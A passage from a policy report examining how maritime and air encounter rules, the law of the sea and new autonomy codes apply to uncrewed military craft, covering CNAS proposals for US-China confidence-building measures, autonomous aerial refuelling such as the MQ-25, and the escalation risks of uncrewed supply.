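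The definition is harder to get around for aircraft. A government could argue that a remotely operated drone is "manned" because its crew is on the ground, but that stretches the word. If the argument fails, the agreement neither restricts how the drone flies nor protects it, so Russia would not have broken the agreement by harassing the MQ-9 that came down in the Black Sea in 2023. CNAS doubts that an agreement would have prevented that collision, because a state that wants to harass a drone can ignore the rules.

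### What a remote operator can supply

These agreements work because a ship normally has someone keeping watch, someone to answer the radio and a commander responsible for it, and because officers can meet afterwards to discuss what happened. A remote operator can do much of this while the link works.

An operator can keep watch through cameras, radar and AIS but sees only what the link can carry and may be supervising several boats at once. When the link fails, software has to act as the look-out. Fletcher and colleagues find no clear guidance on how a craft without a human look-out would satisfy the rules.

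An operator can also answer a warship's call through the boat's radio, if it has one. An autonomous boat would handle coded signals more easily than ordinary speech. Its software could signal every turn it planned and answer a request for its course and speed from navigation data. It would do worse with an unexpected message, such as a warning that the warship is about to fire. A remotely operated boat has a different weakness. When it loses its link, the operator can no longer speak through its radio, just as the boat starts behaving strangely and the other captain most wants an explanation.

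International law has not settled whether a remote operator counts as the master of a ship. A navy can still name an officer responsible for each uncrewed boat, and the state answers to other states for what the boat does, whether or not anyone is aboard. The incentives are different, though. A captain who steers too close risks their career and perhaps their own life and the lives of the crew. The people who wrote a boat's software months earlier run no such risk, and the officer on duty may not have chosen the manoeuvre.

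Discussion afterwards depends least on having a crew, because the officers who attend the meetings would come from headquarters anyway. An uncrewed boat may even provide better evidence, since it can record its position, its commands and continuous video. The US Navy instruction calls clear video by far the most convincing evidence of a violation, although it also asks for part of the reporting ship to appear in the picture for perspective, which a drone's camera may not show. The records may not explain why the boat moved as it did, however. A captain can explain why a ship turned, but engineers would have to reconstruct why the software turned the boat, and their navy might not want to reveal the answer.

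There is also an argument against applying such rules to uncrewed craft. CNAS warns that in a crisis a government may see a violation as grounds for retaliating. Crews usually break the rules on purpose or through poor seamanship, but a software fault could break them without anyone deciding to, and the other side might reasonably treat that as a broken promise. However, a boat that swerves towards a warship would alarm the warship's captain with or without an agreement, and an agreement at least gives the boat's owner a way to explain.

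### Whether an uncrewed craft is a ship

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship in almost the same words as the 1972 agreement. A warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and have a crew under military discipline. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law.

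A boat with nobody aboard does not obviously have a crew. Supporters of a flexible reading argue that its operators ashore are under military discipline, and that the drafters only wanted to ensure that states controlled their warships. The definition matters most in wartime, because only warships may attack merchant ships or stop them for inspection. An unarmed surveillance boat does neither, so it loses little if it does not count as a warship.

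In peacetime the more important question is sovereign immunity, which protects a vessel from boarding, search and seizure by other states. Under the convention, both warships and other government ships on non-commercial service have it. An unarmed naval craft can therefore be immune without being a warship, but unless it can claim protection on some other ground it must be a "ship", a term the convention does not define.

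The United States takes the broadest view. Under its 2022 naval law handbook, an uncrewed system can operate independently as a ship and use the sea in any lawful way, including for surveillance. Navy policy claims immunity for state-owned ships on government service, and Washington called the glider that China took in 2016 a sovereign immune vessel. Fletcher and colleagues found broad support for treating uncrewed craft as ships in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021, and a Canadian court ruled in 2002 that a craft can be a vessel without a crew on board. But all five countries are close allies, and the review concludes that they have not established a common definition in customary law.

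Royal Navy legal adviser Tuckett's presentation *What's in a name* also considers classing uncrewed craft as equipment or weapons instead of ships. As equipment, a glider would be more like a buoy. It would still belong to the navy that launched it, so another state would have no general right to keep it, but it would not have a ship's rights, such as innocent passage. Classing a craft as a weapon would create a duty to review whether its use would be lawful. That label suits the explosive boats that prompted the presentation better than a boat that only carries a camera.

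The case for immunity seems strongest for a large, marked vessel that a navy owns and runs. It is weaker for a small glider, which another navy can plausibly claim not to recognise, and for contractor-run craft, such as the Saildrones working for the US Navy that Iran took in 2022. China and Iran returned the craft they had taken within days, so neither dispute produced a ruling.

A craft that claims the rights of a ship also takes on its duties, including helping people in danger at sea. The United States says this duty applies to uncrewed craft too. British industry guidance asks operators to do their best to alert the rescue services, while some other states argue that an uncrewed craft is unable to help. Fletcher and colleagues note that the duty has always depended on what a ship can reasonably do. By that standard, a drone boat might satisfy it by reporting a lifeboat and staying nearby.

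There is less argument about status in the air. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, leaves military aircraft largely to their own governments but requires those governments to show due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. It also bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without permission. A drone that loses its link and crosses a border breaks this rule even if nobody intended it to.

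### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Britain had raised the subject there in 2015, according to *Navigating New Waters* (Stępień, 2024), and from 2018 to 2021 the agency reviewed how its existing treaties would apply. The code distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from ordinary ships with automated decision aids to ships that operate without any human involvement. It covers remote operation, communications links, cybersecurity, navigation, machinery, fire protection, cargo, watchkeeping, and search and rescue, according to *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026). In its earlier review, the agency had found it unclear who counts as the master, what remote operators are responsible for, and who is liable when software makes the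 decision.

For now, states can choose whether to apply the code. The IMO planned to gather experience with it from late 2026 and start work on a mandatory version in 2028. It aims to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The code will not directly govern naval craft, even when it becomes mandatory. It applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of the main treaty on safety at sea, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). That chapter excludes warships and cargo ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, so small civilian craft like the one on Lake Erie are also outside the code. The code could still affect military supply, because navies charter commercial cargo ships, and an autonomous one would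 probably have to meet the same standards as other civilian ships. Courts and investigators may also use the code as a benchmark after a naval drone boat hits a merchant ship.

### Agreements that states have since amended

Britain and Russia signed a protocol in Moscow on 27 May 2021 to update their 1986 agreement. The *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2021) deletes the word "manned" from the definition of aircraft, which would bring military drones under the rules, but the definition of a warship still requires a crew. The protocol also moves the duty to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft from "commanders of aircraft" to the "aircraft" themselves.

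The protocol also requires ships to make radio contact when they come within 20 cables (two nautical miles) of each other by day, or 30 cables (three nautical miles) by night or in poor visibility. By day, two ships closing at a combined 30 knots would have four minutes to talk before they met.

The protocol also forbids ships from deliberately jamming the communications of the other side's ships and aircraft. Once drones count as aircraft, this would seem to prohibit cutting a drone's control link. The Swedish navy jammed an approaching drone in February 2026. A captain who followed the rule strictly could not do that and would have fewer options short of firing, though a captain acting in self-defence would presumably ignore the rule.

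It is doubtful whether the protocol ever took effect. It was not in force when the British government published it in June 2021. The UK Parliament's *Protocol, done at Moscow on 27 May 2021* (2021) shows that parliamentary scrutiny ended that July, which left the government free to ratify, but lists no further step. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine seven months after scrutiny ended.

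Norway and Russia made a similar change when they updated their 1990 agreement. High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea* reports that the update extends the agreement to remotely operated vehicles and bans dangerous use of lasers. The two countries finished the text in August 2021, according to Defense News' *Norway and Russia sharpen transparency pact on warship aircraft moves* (2021), and signed it on 14 December. The Barents Observer's *Norway & Russia update agreement to avoid dangerous aircraft, warship encounters* reports that the update also provides for yearly military consultations, and that the Norwegian military headquarters already had a Skype link to Russia's Northern Fleet.

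Neither amendment clearly settles how the rules apply to autonomous craft. The Norwegian one, as reported, refers to remotely operated vehicles, which have a person in control. The British one would cover any military aircraft, including autonomous ones, but not uncrewed warships. Both date from 2021, when these governments were still willing to negotiate with Moscow. In the Pacific, CNAS was still urging the United States and China to extend their memoranda to uncrewed systems in 2024.

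## Proposed rules for uncrewed craft

The rules for encounters between US and Chinese forces still do not clearly cover uncrewed craft. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre sketched a new agreement for such craft in 2021, and Thomas Shugart set out how to extend the existing rules to them in 2024. CNAS published both proposals, but neither government appears to have adopted either one.

### The International Autonomous Incidents Agreement

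Horowitz and Scharre made their proposal in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that software would keep following its instructions after the situation had changed. A captain ordered to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can interpret that order as events unfold, but a programmer has to decide what it means weeks or months ahead. AI models have become much better at interpreting broad instructions since 2021, which weakens the argument, but a government still cannot recall a craft after losing contact with it.

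The agreement's two models were the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and prize law, the rules that European states developed between the 12th and 19th centuries for capturing ships in wartime. Governments often could not direct their warships and privateers (private ships with a government's licence to attack enemy trade) at sea, much as they cannot direct a drone boat with no communications link. The rules therefore covered which ships these vessels could attack, how they had to mark themselves and how they had to treat a captured crew.

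The new agreement would set rules of behaviour for autonomous craft. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. It would not need to be legally binding, but the parties would probably have to write it down so that they all expected the same things.

Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the state that broke it. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender works this way, because an army that ignores it gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. For armed machines, Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which a state announces that its craft will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this and kept its word, no machine would fire first. Unarmed craft cannot fire back, so the posture does not apply to them.

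States could also use paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous their craft are. Fighter pilots sometimes tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and other pilots believe the signal because they can see the missiles. A light that means "autonomous" would not give observers that kind of proof. Horowitz and Scharre add that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

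Their proposal to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas has a different weakness. The riskiest areas are those that more than one state claims, and a government that keeps its craft out may seem to be giving up its claim.

States also abandon rules that put them at too great a military disadvantage. In the First World War submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring surveillance boats to broadcast their position at all times might fail for the same reason, since navies want those boats to be hard to find.

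The idea has had some support in China. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. The article was not government policy. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, looks at ways to make the trade in armed uncrewed vessels more transparent. UNIDIR identified 60 development programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries, and almost half of the vessels it reviewed can carry weapons. Transparency about armed vessels would not govern how unarmed ones behave, but it might help a captain judge whether an unfamiliar boat could be dangerous.

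### What a rival can check

Shugart's report grew out of the 2021 proposal. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and a second fund each gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

Shugart starts from the low trust between Washington and Beijing. If one side cannot check whether the other is keeping a promise, it may suspect cheating even when there is none. He therefore separates the features of an uncrewed craft that a rival can observe from those it can't. The table follows the CNAS lists, with short explanations added.

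| What a rival wants to know | Can it check? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Yes | Radar and cameras |
| Lights and markings | Yes | Visible from nearby |
| What the craft broadcasts | Yes | Comparison with the radar track |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | Yes | Observation over time |
| Whether it is armed | Sometimes | Visual inspection, for some craft |
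| Whether a person or software is steering | No | The difference lies in the software |
| Its instructions for an emergency | No | They are in its code or its operators' training |
| How its owner would react to losing it | No | Intentions are hidden and can change |
| Which state or company operates it | No | Navies hire contractors, and several states buy the same models |
| How many are in the region | No | Many are small and hard to detect |
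| Whether it carries a nuclear weapon | No | Checking would probably mean going on board |

If two navies banned autonomous boats from a strait but allowed remotely operated ones, an observer who guessed the mode of control correctly 70% of the time would wrongly accuse 30 of every 100 boats that obeyed the rule. If the navies instead banned all uncrewed boats from coming within 500 metres of a warship, radar could show whether a boat had broken the rule in nearly every case. The mode of control can also change during a voyage. Founders Pledge expects many remotely operated craft to switch to autonomous operation when they lose communications, so a boat could begin violating a ban on autonomous boats without changing course.

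Rules on behaviour have limits too. They are hard to enforce underwater, where rivals may not see the craft at all. They also do not show other captains what a craft will do in an emergency. Publishing its emergency instructions would help those captains, but it would also help anyone who wanted to harass the craft. CNAS notes that an opponent might deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts.

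China tends to see verification as favouring the stronger side and as something that should come after trust. Beijing may find radar and camera checks easier to accept because they don't require inspectors on board.

### Shugart's three steps

As a first step, Shugart wants the United States to declare that it will apply the Qingdao code and its memoranda with China to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. He hopes other navies that use the code, such as those of Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia and France, will make matching statements about it. Washington could suspend its declaration at any time.

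The next step would be to negotiate small amendments through the existing US-China maritime talks. The 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships because it uses the law of the sea's definition of a military vessel, which requires a crew. It discourages shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that it has no guidance against blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Its radio procedures may not suit craft that cannot use the usual frequencies. The 2015 rules for aircraft are unclear about how drones should avoid collisions, especially with each other.

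The third step would be a fuller set of measures:

- radio frequencies on which uncrewed and crewed craft can communicate, where feasible
- no blinding of navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, and no interference with control and communication systems
- a duty to fly uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise hazards to others
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft
- a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control
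- areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed, which either side could announce in a crisis

Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from the measures, except the nuclear ban, for as long as it wanted. A government is more likely to sign rules it can suspend, but it would probably use the exemption when tensions were highest.

The nuclear ban does not fit Shugart's own principle, since he lists nuclear weapons among the things a rival cannot readily check. One expert also told CNAS that the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre offer a partial answer in their discussion of nuclear launch decisions, where they argue that a state can adopt a restriction it wants for its own reasons without first verifying what others do.

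The signal for loss of control could prevent many mistaken shootdowns, but only if attackers rarely fake it. In the earlier example of a commander facing 10,000 uncrewed aircraft, 4,100 kept approaching after a warning, and 180 of those were attackers. Suppose 80% of the 3,920 harmless ones send the signal. If 20% of the attackers fake it, an aircraft sending the signal has a 1.1% chance of being an attacker. That is below the 2% at which firing is worthwhile, so the commander holds fire and spares 3,136 harmless aircraft. If half the attackers fake it, the chance rises to 2.8% and the commander shoots. The commander starts firing on aircraft that send the signal when about 35% of attackers fake it. A state that fakes the signal also puts its own lost craft at risk, which is the kind of penalty Horowitz and Scharre wanted, but a state about to start a war may not care about that risk.

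Official responses have been limited. The US government had already issued a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023, and representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to apply it, but it contains general principles rather than rules for encounters. The US-China talks that Shugart wanted to use have continued. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had applied their encounter rules over the past year, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The Chinese navy's statement does not mention uncrewed craft. A Chinese expert cited in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that communication and emergency-response mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from escalating,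 which is similar to the argument for a hotline.

### The tabletop exercise

In 2023 CNAS tested a draft of the proposals at a workshop in Washington. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and staff of AI companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran the exercise. In the scenario, set in 2030, China held live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The organisers split the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would unfold, depending on which measures China and the United States had agreed beforehand.

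The exercise suggested that one or both sides might set the measures aside in a full crisis. Uncrewed craft could then serve as what CNAS calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to pressure an opponent without risking lives. Shugart and Lin-Greenberg both think governments may confront each other more often but find it easier to step back afterwards.

This finding is a problem for some of the proposed rules, such as a ban on jamming. A half-rung on the escalation ladder is useful only if governments are willing to jam, block or shoot down each other's machines, and the ban would remove one of the milder options. Rules that help captains identify a craft or recognise a malfunction do not have this drawback. Governments would have less reason to suspend them in a crisis, although an opponent might still exploit them.

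The participants also concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China rejected or ignored them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart argued that this would require little change, because the US would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. It would also pressure Beijing and reduce any confusion caused by the US.

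The exercise is modest evidence for either conclusion. Shugart drafted the measures and convened the exercise that tested them. In the discussion before the game, participants who had recently joined unofficial talks with Chinese experts described what they thought Beijing would accept, but their accounts are a poor substitute for having Chinese officers play their own side.

### A boat adrift in claimed waters

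If an unarmed American surveillance boat lost its control link in the South China Sea and drifted towards an island that China controls, Shugart's proposals would have it signal that nobody was controlling it. A Chinese captain could then check whether its movement matched the current. At one knot, the boat would take 12 hours to cross a 12-nautical-mile territorial sea, leaving plenty of time for the two sides to talk by phone. A drone flying at 100 knots would cross it in about seven minutes.

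Advance notice would make the American explanation more credible, because China would already know about the patrol. But navies would be reluctant to announce surveillance missions, and even civilian operators do not always give notice. In July 2026 the US Coast Guard found several uncrewed craft operating near major West Coast ports without prior coordination, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026). The Coast Guard strongly recommended that operators notify local port officials as early as practicable.

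The proposals would do less to settle what happens to the boat. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, and an amendment could extend that protection to uncrewed vessels. China might still tow the boat away on the grounds that it was in Chinese waters. The rules can help show that the boat was not attacking, but they cannot resolve a dispute over whose waters it was in.

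### A deliberate ramming

Rules could make it harder for a patrol ship's captain to excuse running down an uncrewed boat, though none would physically prevent it. The captain could not easily claim to have missed a boat that was showing its lights, broadcasting its position and answering the radio.

If an uncrewed boat rams another vessel, its owner can blame the software. A rule on behaviour helps because the other side does not have to prove intent. If the boat comes too close, its owner must explain and perhaps pay compensation, whatever the cause. Baker (2025) argues in *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed vessels in the "gray zone" between peace and war, that gaps in maritime law let states misuse these vessels with few legal consequences. Baker does not expect the law alone to deter such behaviour consistently, and warns that a state may misjudge how strongly its opponent will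 respond.

### A contractor's boat

A contractor's boat may watch shipping for a navy without being a naval vessel. Rules that covered only military vessels would neither protect nor bind it, and a navy could avoid them by hiring more contractors. Baker notes that many commercial, academic and government craft do civilian work that also contributes to military awareness, so it would be hard to decide by purpose which craft the rules should cover.

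Rules that applied to every uncrewed craft near a warship would avoid the problem, because a captain could see whether a boat was too close without knowing who operated it. The captain would still need to know whom to call. The simplest solution would be for governments to accept responsibility for their contractors' boats and give each other the boats' identification numbers in advance, although a government that wanted to deny involvement would refuse.

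### States that want an incident

Some states may want confusion. Shugart, Pottinger and Turpin suspect that Beijing uses risky encounters to discourage American operations near China. If so, rules that made encounters safer would take away some of Beijing's leverage. But Chinese military doctrine stresses keeping "effective control" of a crisis, which gives Beijing a reason to prevent incidents it did not choose.

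India and China had several agreements to limit tension on their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes from 2020. Because the agreements restricted weapons there, the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of firearms, and CNAS thinks this may have kept the death toll down. Both sides now regularly violate the agreements. A similar rule for uncrewed craft might limit how a state interferes with a drone, for example by allowing the state to block the drone's path but not to fire on it.

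Rules that prevent only accidents still change how governments interpret the remaining incidents. Suppose there are 100 dangerous encounters a year, 10 of them deliberate. If rules prevent 60 of the 90 accidents and none of the deliberate acts, 40 encounters remain and the deliberate share rises from 10% to 25%. A state that harasses drones would find it harder to pass this off as an accident. But a state whose drone had malfunctioned would also find it harder to convince others of this, so a reliable loss-of-control signal and a working hotline would matter more.

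## Autonomous refuelling and supply

Aerial refuelling deliberately brings two aircraft within a few metres of each other, usually with tonnes of fuel on board, whereas encounter rules aim to keep ships and aircraft apart.

Aircraft refuel in flight by two main methods. In probe-and-drogue refuelling, which US Navy aircraft use, the tanker trails a hose with a basket (the drogue) on the end, and the receiving aircraft pushes a tube (the probe) into the basket. In the boom method, common in the US Air Force, the receiver holds position just behind and below the tanker while an operator on the tanker steers a rigid pipe into a socket on the receiver.

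### How automated refuelling works

*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the probe-and-drogue method into rendezvous, positioning behind the tanker, docking, fuel transfer and disconnection. *Standardizing Automated Air-to-Air Refuelling* (McLaughlin and Pilling, 2018) describes procedures that an international group of specialists drafted for NATO, in which computers fly each stage but the drone's operator has to approve the move to the next one.

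For the rendezvous, the tanker sends its exact position over a data link, and the receiving drone flies to a point 1,000 feet below and 1,500 feet behind it. There, the operators check that the drone is navigating accurately before letting it come closer. Bad position data or a broken link should stop the process at this point, while the aircraft are still well apart.

During the approach, the tanker's crew or operator sends the drone to a series of agreed positions. The drone confirms each command and reports when it arrives. If the drone receives a command twice by mistake, it replies that it has already carried out the command. McLaughlin and Pilling warn that the drone reacts almost instantly, so operators must know exactly what a command will do before they send it.

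Contact is the hardest step in refuelling with a drogue. Turbulence and the tanker's wake swing the basket around, and the air that the receiver pushes ahead of its nose can shove the basket away just as the probe arrives. Jang and colleagues tested a controller that allows for sudden disturbances and for errors in measuring the basket's position. In their simulation, an F-14 fighter approached an A330 tanker, using a camera as well as satellite navigation for the last six metres. An ordinary controller put the probe within 30 centimetres of the basket's centre in 34 of 50 runs, and the new one did so in 45. The new controller's roll commands were about twice as large on average. The simulated tanker flew straight and level in calm air. The runs ended when the probe reached the basket, so they did not test whether the probe would lock in place or whether fuel would flow.

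Fuel transfer can take several minutes. The receiver grows heavier and the tanker lighter, so both must keep adjusting to stay in formation. In boom refuelling, the receiver has to stay within a small region around the contact position, as *Comparison of Feature Point Extraction Algorithms for Vision Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2014) explains. Equipment can also fail after a successful contact. *Three-point Tanker Installation*, part of an old Royal Air Force manual for a crewed tanker, covers fuel that does not flow, a probe stuck in the coupling and a hose that will not wind in. An uncrewed tanker's operator would have to handle these faults over a radio link.

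The receiver normally separates by backing away. In an emergency, either operator can order a breakaway, which moves the aircraft apart in height and distance. If the data link fails, the receiver descends 1,000 feet and turns 30 degrees away from the tanker's last known position.

That last manoeuvre prevents a collision but could cause a border incident. At the simulated speed of about 350 knots, a drone that turned 30 degrees towards a border 12 nautical miles away would cross it in about four minutes unless it turned again. Planners can avoid this by choosing which side of the tanker the drone uses, or by flying the tanker further from the border.

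### The MQ-25 and automated booms

The US Navy's MQ-25A Stingray, made by Boeing, is an uncrewed tanker for aircraft carriers. The pilot of the receiving aircraft does the docking, which is the hardest part of refuelling, while the drone flies steadily and trails its hose. A prototype has refuelled three types of crewed aircraft, including the F/A-18 and F-35C fighters, according to Defense One's *Navy’s drone refueler notches first flight* (2026).

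The first operational MQ-25 Stingray flew on 25 April 2026. Boeing (2026) stated that it taxied, took off, flew and landed autonomously. Navy and Boeing pilots controlled it from a ground station, according to Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). The MQ-25 therefore combines autonomous flying with remote supervision.

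The Navy originally expected the MQ-25A Stingray to be operational by 2024 but now expects this in February 2029. It plans to buy 76, including test aircraft. *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval* (Lobeda, 2026) reports that the Navy approved low-rate production in May 2026, starting with three aircraft.

In October the Navy announced that the carrier USS *Ronald Reagan*, at sea in the Pacific, had connected to an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away in Illinois and controlled it by satellite. Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), which carries the Navy's statement, describes a test of procedures, networks and interfaces and does not mention a flight. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that by November, Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the drone to a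 carrier for the first time. Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* notes that the MQ-25 will also do surveillance, so an opponent who correctly identifies one will not know whether it is there to refuel fighters or to watch.

Crewed tankers are also becoming more automated. In 2022 Spanish authorities certified the Airbus A330 tanker for automatic boom refuelling in daylight. Cameras and software guide the boom while an operator on board supervises. In 2015 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy drone, had already become the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight, taking fuel from a crewed tanker.

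### Uncrewed supply craft

Uncrewed cargo craft have been in service longer than uncrewed tankers. From 2011 to 2014 the US Marine Corps used an uncrewed version of the K-MAX helicopter to carry cargo between bases in Afghanistan, which kept some supplies off roads where bombs were common. One crashed in 2013 without hurting anyone. The Marines have since bought the TRV-150, a much smaller drone that carries up to 150 pounds over a few miles.

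The Marines have tested a long, low boat like those drug smugglers use. It is meant to carry supplies, including anti-ship missiles, to small units on islands. An opponent who knew its cargo would hardly treat the boat as harmless, even though it doesn't fire the missiles.

Ukrainian and Russian troops use small ground vehicles to take ammunition and food to positions that trucks cannot safely reach. Most are remotely operated. Losses of these vehicles, like the wartime Reaper losses over Iran, are weak evidence about escalation in peacetime.

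### The Palomares collision

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with its KC-135 tanker while refuelling over the coast of south-eastern Spain. The bomber was on airborne alert, a programme that kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. One of the bomber's pilots later recalled that it came in a little fast and began to overrun the tanker, and that nobody called for a breakaway. All four men on the tanker died, as did three of the seven on the bomber.

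The B-52 was carrying four hydrogen bombs. There was no nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground near the village of Palomares, scattering plutonium over the surrounding land. A third bomb landed nearly intact. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took 80 days to recover it.

Spain barred American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace, and the Soviet Union used the accident to criticise American bomber flights. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to South Carolina but left some contamination behind. In 2015 Spain and the United States signed a statement of intent to clean up more of it.

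Much of this could happen again with an uncrewed tanker. The receiver could still arrive too fast, and burning wreckage could fall on another country. Software or a remote operator would have to call the breakaway in time, and either could miss the danger as the crews did in 1966. No one would die aboard the tanker, as four people did then. A drogue tanker such as the MQ-25 also has no rigid boom to strike the receiver, although a fighter could still hit the hose or the tanker itself.

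The Palomares refuelling accident became an international matter because of the bombs and the location, neither of which had anything to do with the tanker having a crew. The United States ended its airborne alert flights in 1968 after the crash near Thule, so a routine refuelling today is much less likely to involve nuclear weapons. The accident caused a diplomatic dispute lasting decades with Spain, a partner that hosted American bases, but it did not lead to military escalation. The risk of escalation would probably be higher if wreckage fell on a hostile state during a crisis.

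### Forward supplies as a sign of attack

An army cannot fight for long without fuel, ammunition and medical supplies, so intelligence agencies look for these moving towards a border. In January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies near Ukraine, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion the following month. In June 2025 users of public flight-tracking sites saw about 30 American tanker aircraft crossing the Atlantic, and within a week American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites. Both were crewed operations, and observers who suspected an attack were right.

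Supplies also move for exercises and routine restocking, which is why some agreements require states to announce large exercises in advance. Suppose the weekly chance of an attack is 1%, an attacker visibly moves supplies forward 95% of the time, and a state with no plan to attack moves them forward in 10% of weeks. After seeing such a movement, an opponent should put the chance of attack at about 9%. If uncrewed craft made supply runs so cheap that they happened in half of all peaceful weeks, the same sighting would raise the chance only to about 2%.

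Routine uncrewed supply would therefore cause fewer false alarms but also give less warning of a real attack. Warning can help keep the peace because it gives the threatened state time to prepare its defences, or its diplomats time to ask what is going on, before anyone fires.

Supply boats that are hard to see remove that warning. With the original figures, the chance of attack in a week with no visible movement is about 0.06%. If stealthy boats let half of all attackers prepare unseen, it rises to about 0.6%. The risk is still small, but a government could be less confident that a quiet week was safe.

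Uncrewed supply movements could plausibly alarm an opponent, but there is no well-documented case of a state escalating because it misread them. The known warning signs came from large crewed operations, which are much easier to notice than a few cargo drones.

### Longer reach and longer patrols

The US Navy describes the MQ-25 as a way to strike at longer range. Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao said when announcing the production decision that uncrewed refuelling "extends our reach against any adversary". The drone will also take over refuelling from Super Hornet fighters, leaving more of them for strike missions.

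If fighters can normally strike targets 500 nautical miles from their carrier and refuelling adds 250, the area within reach grows by a factor of 2.25. A fighter that can patrol for two hours could also stay for four by taking on two more hours' worth of fuel. The Navy could then maintain the same patrol with half as many flights, or keep twice as many fighters near the opponent with the same number of flights.

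But the extra 250 miles would also let a carrier reach the same targets from further away, where fewer of an opponent's missiles could hit it. A commander who is less afraid of losing the carrier has less reason to strike first. The effect on crisis stability therefore depends on where the Navy puts its carriers, which an opponent can often observe. Moving them back would reassure the opponent, but keeping them close with the added range would worry it more.

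Better supply can also give a government more time. In 1982 Sandy Woodward, the commander of the British force sent to retake the Falkland Islands, expected his ships to start wearing out by about mid-June. Winter was also approaching, so British forces had to land by late May or risk not being able to land at all. This deadline left less time for negotiation, although fighting had already begun. Winter would still have limited the time available if the force had had more fuel and spare parts, but a force that can stay at sea longer is under less pressure to act before its supplies run out.

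However, depending on an uncrewed tanker could put crewed aircraft in danger. If the tanker's link or hose fails while several fighters are waiting for fuel, the pilots may have to land wherever they can, perhaps in a country that doesn't want them. Crews could reduce the risk by keeping enough fuel to reach a friendly airfield, but they would give up some of the extra range that refuelling provides.

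There is no direct evidence yet on whether uncrewed tankers increase escalation, since the MQ-25 is more than two years from being operational. Crewed tankers have supported long patrols and strikes for decades, so an uncrewed tanker would extend an existing practice. It may greatly improve the Navy's carrier operations without suddenly changing what an opponent faces.

### Supply craft as targets

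An opponent can destroy an uncrewed supply craft without killing anyone, and governments have usually reacted more mildly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. This makes the craft tempting targets for a state that wants to apply pressure without starting a war.

The dispute over Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea shows what autonomous supply might change. Crewed boats supply a small Philippine garrison that lives there on a grounded ship. In May 2024 President Marcos said that a wilful act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. On 17 June Chinese personnel blocked a supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The two governments reached a provisional arrangement on supply missions the following month.

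If the supply boats had been uncrewed, Chinese forces could have seized or sunk them with less risk of causing the deaths Marcos had warned about. But the garrison would still have needed food. A government may tolerate the loss of a boat and still feel forced to act when the people waiting for its cargo run short of supplies, so the boat's price is a poor measure of how much its loss matters.

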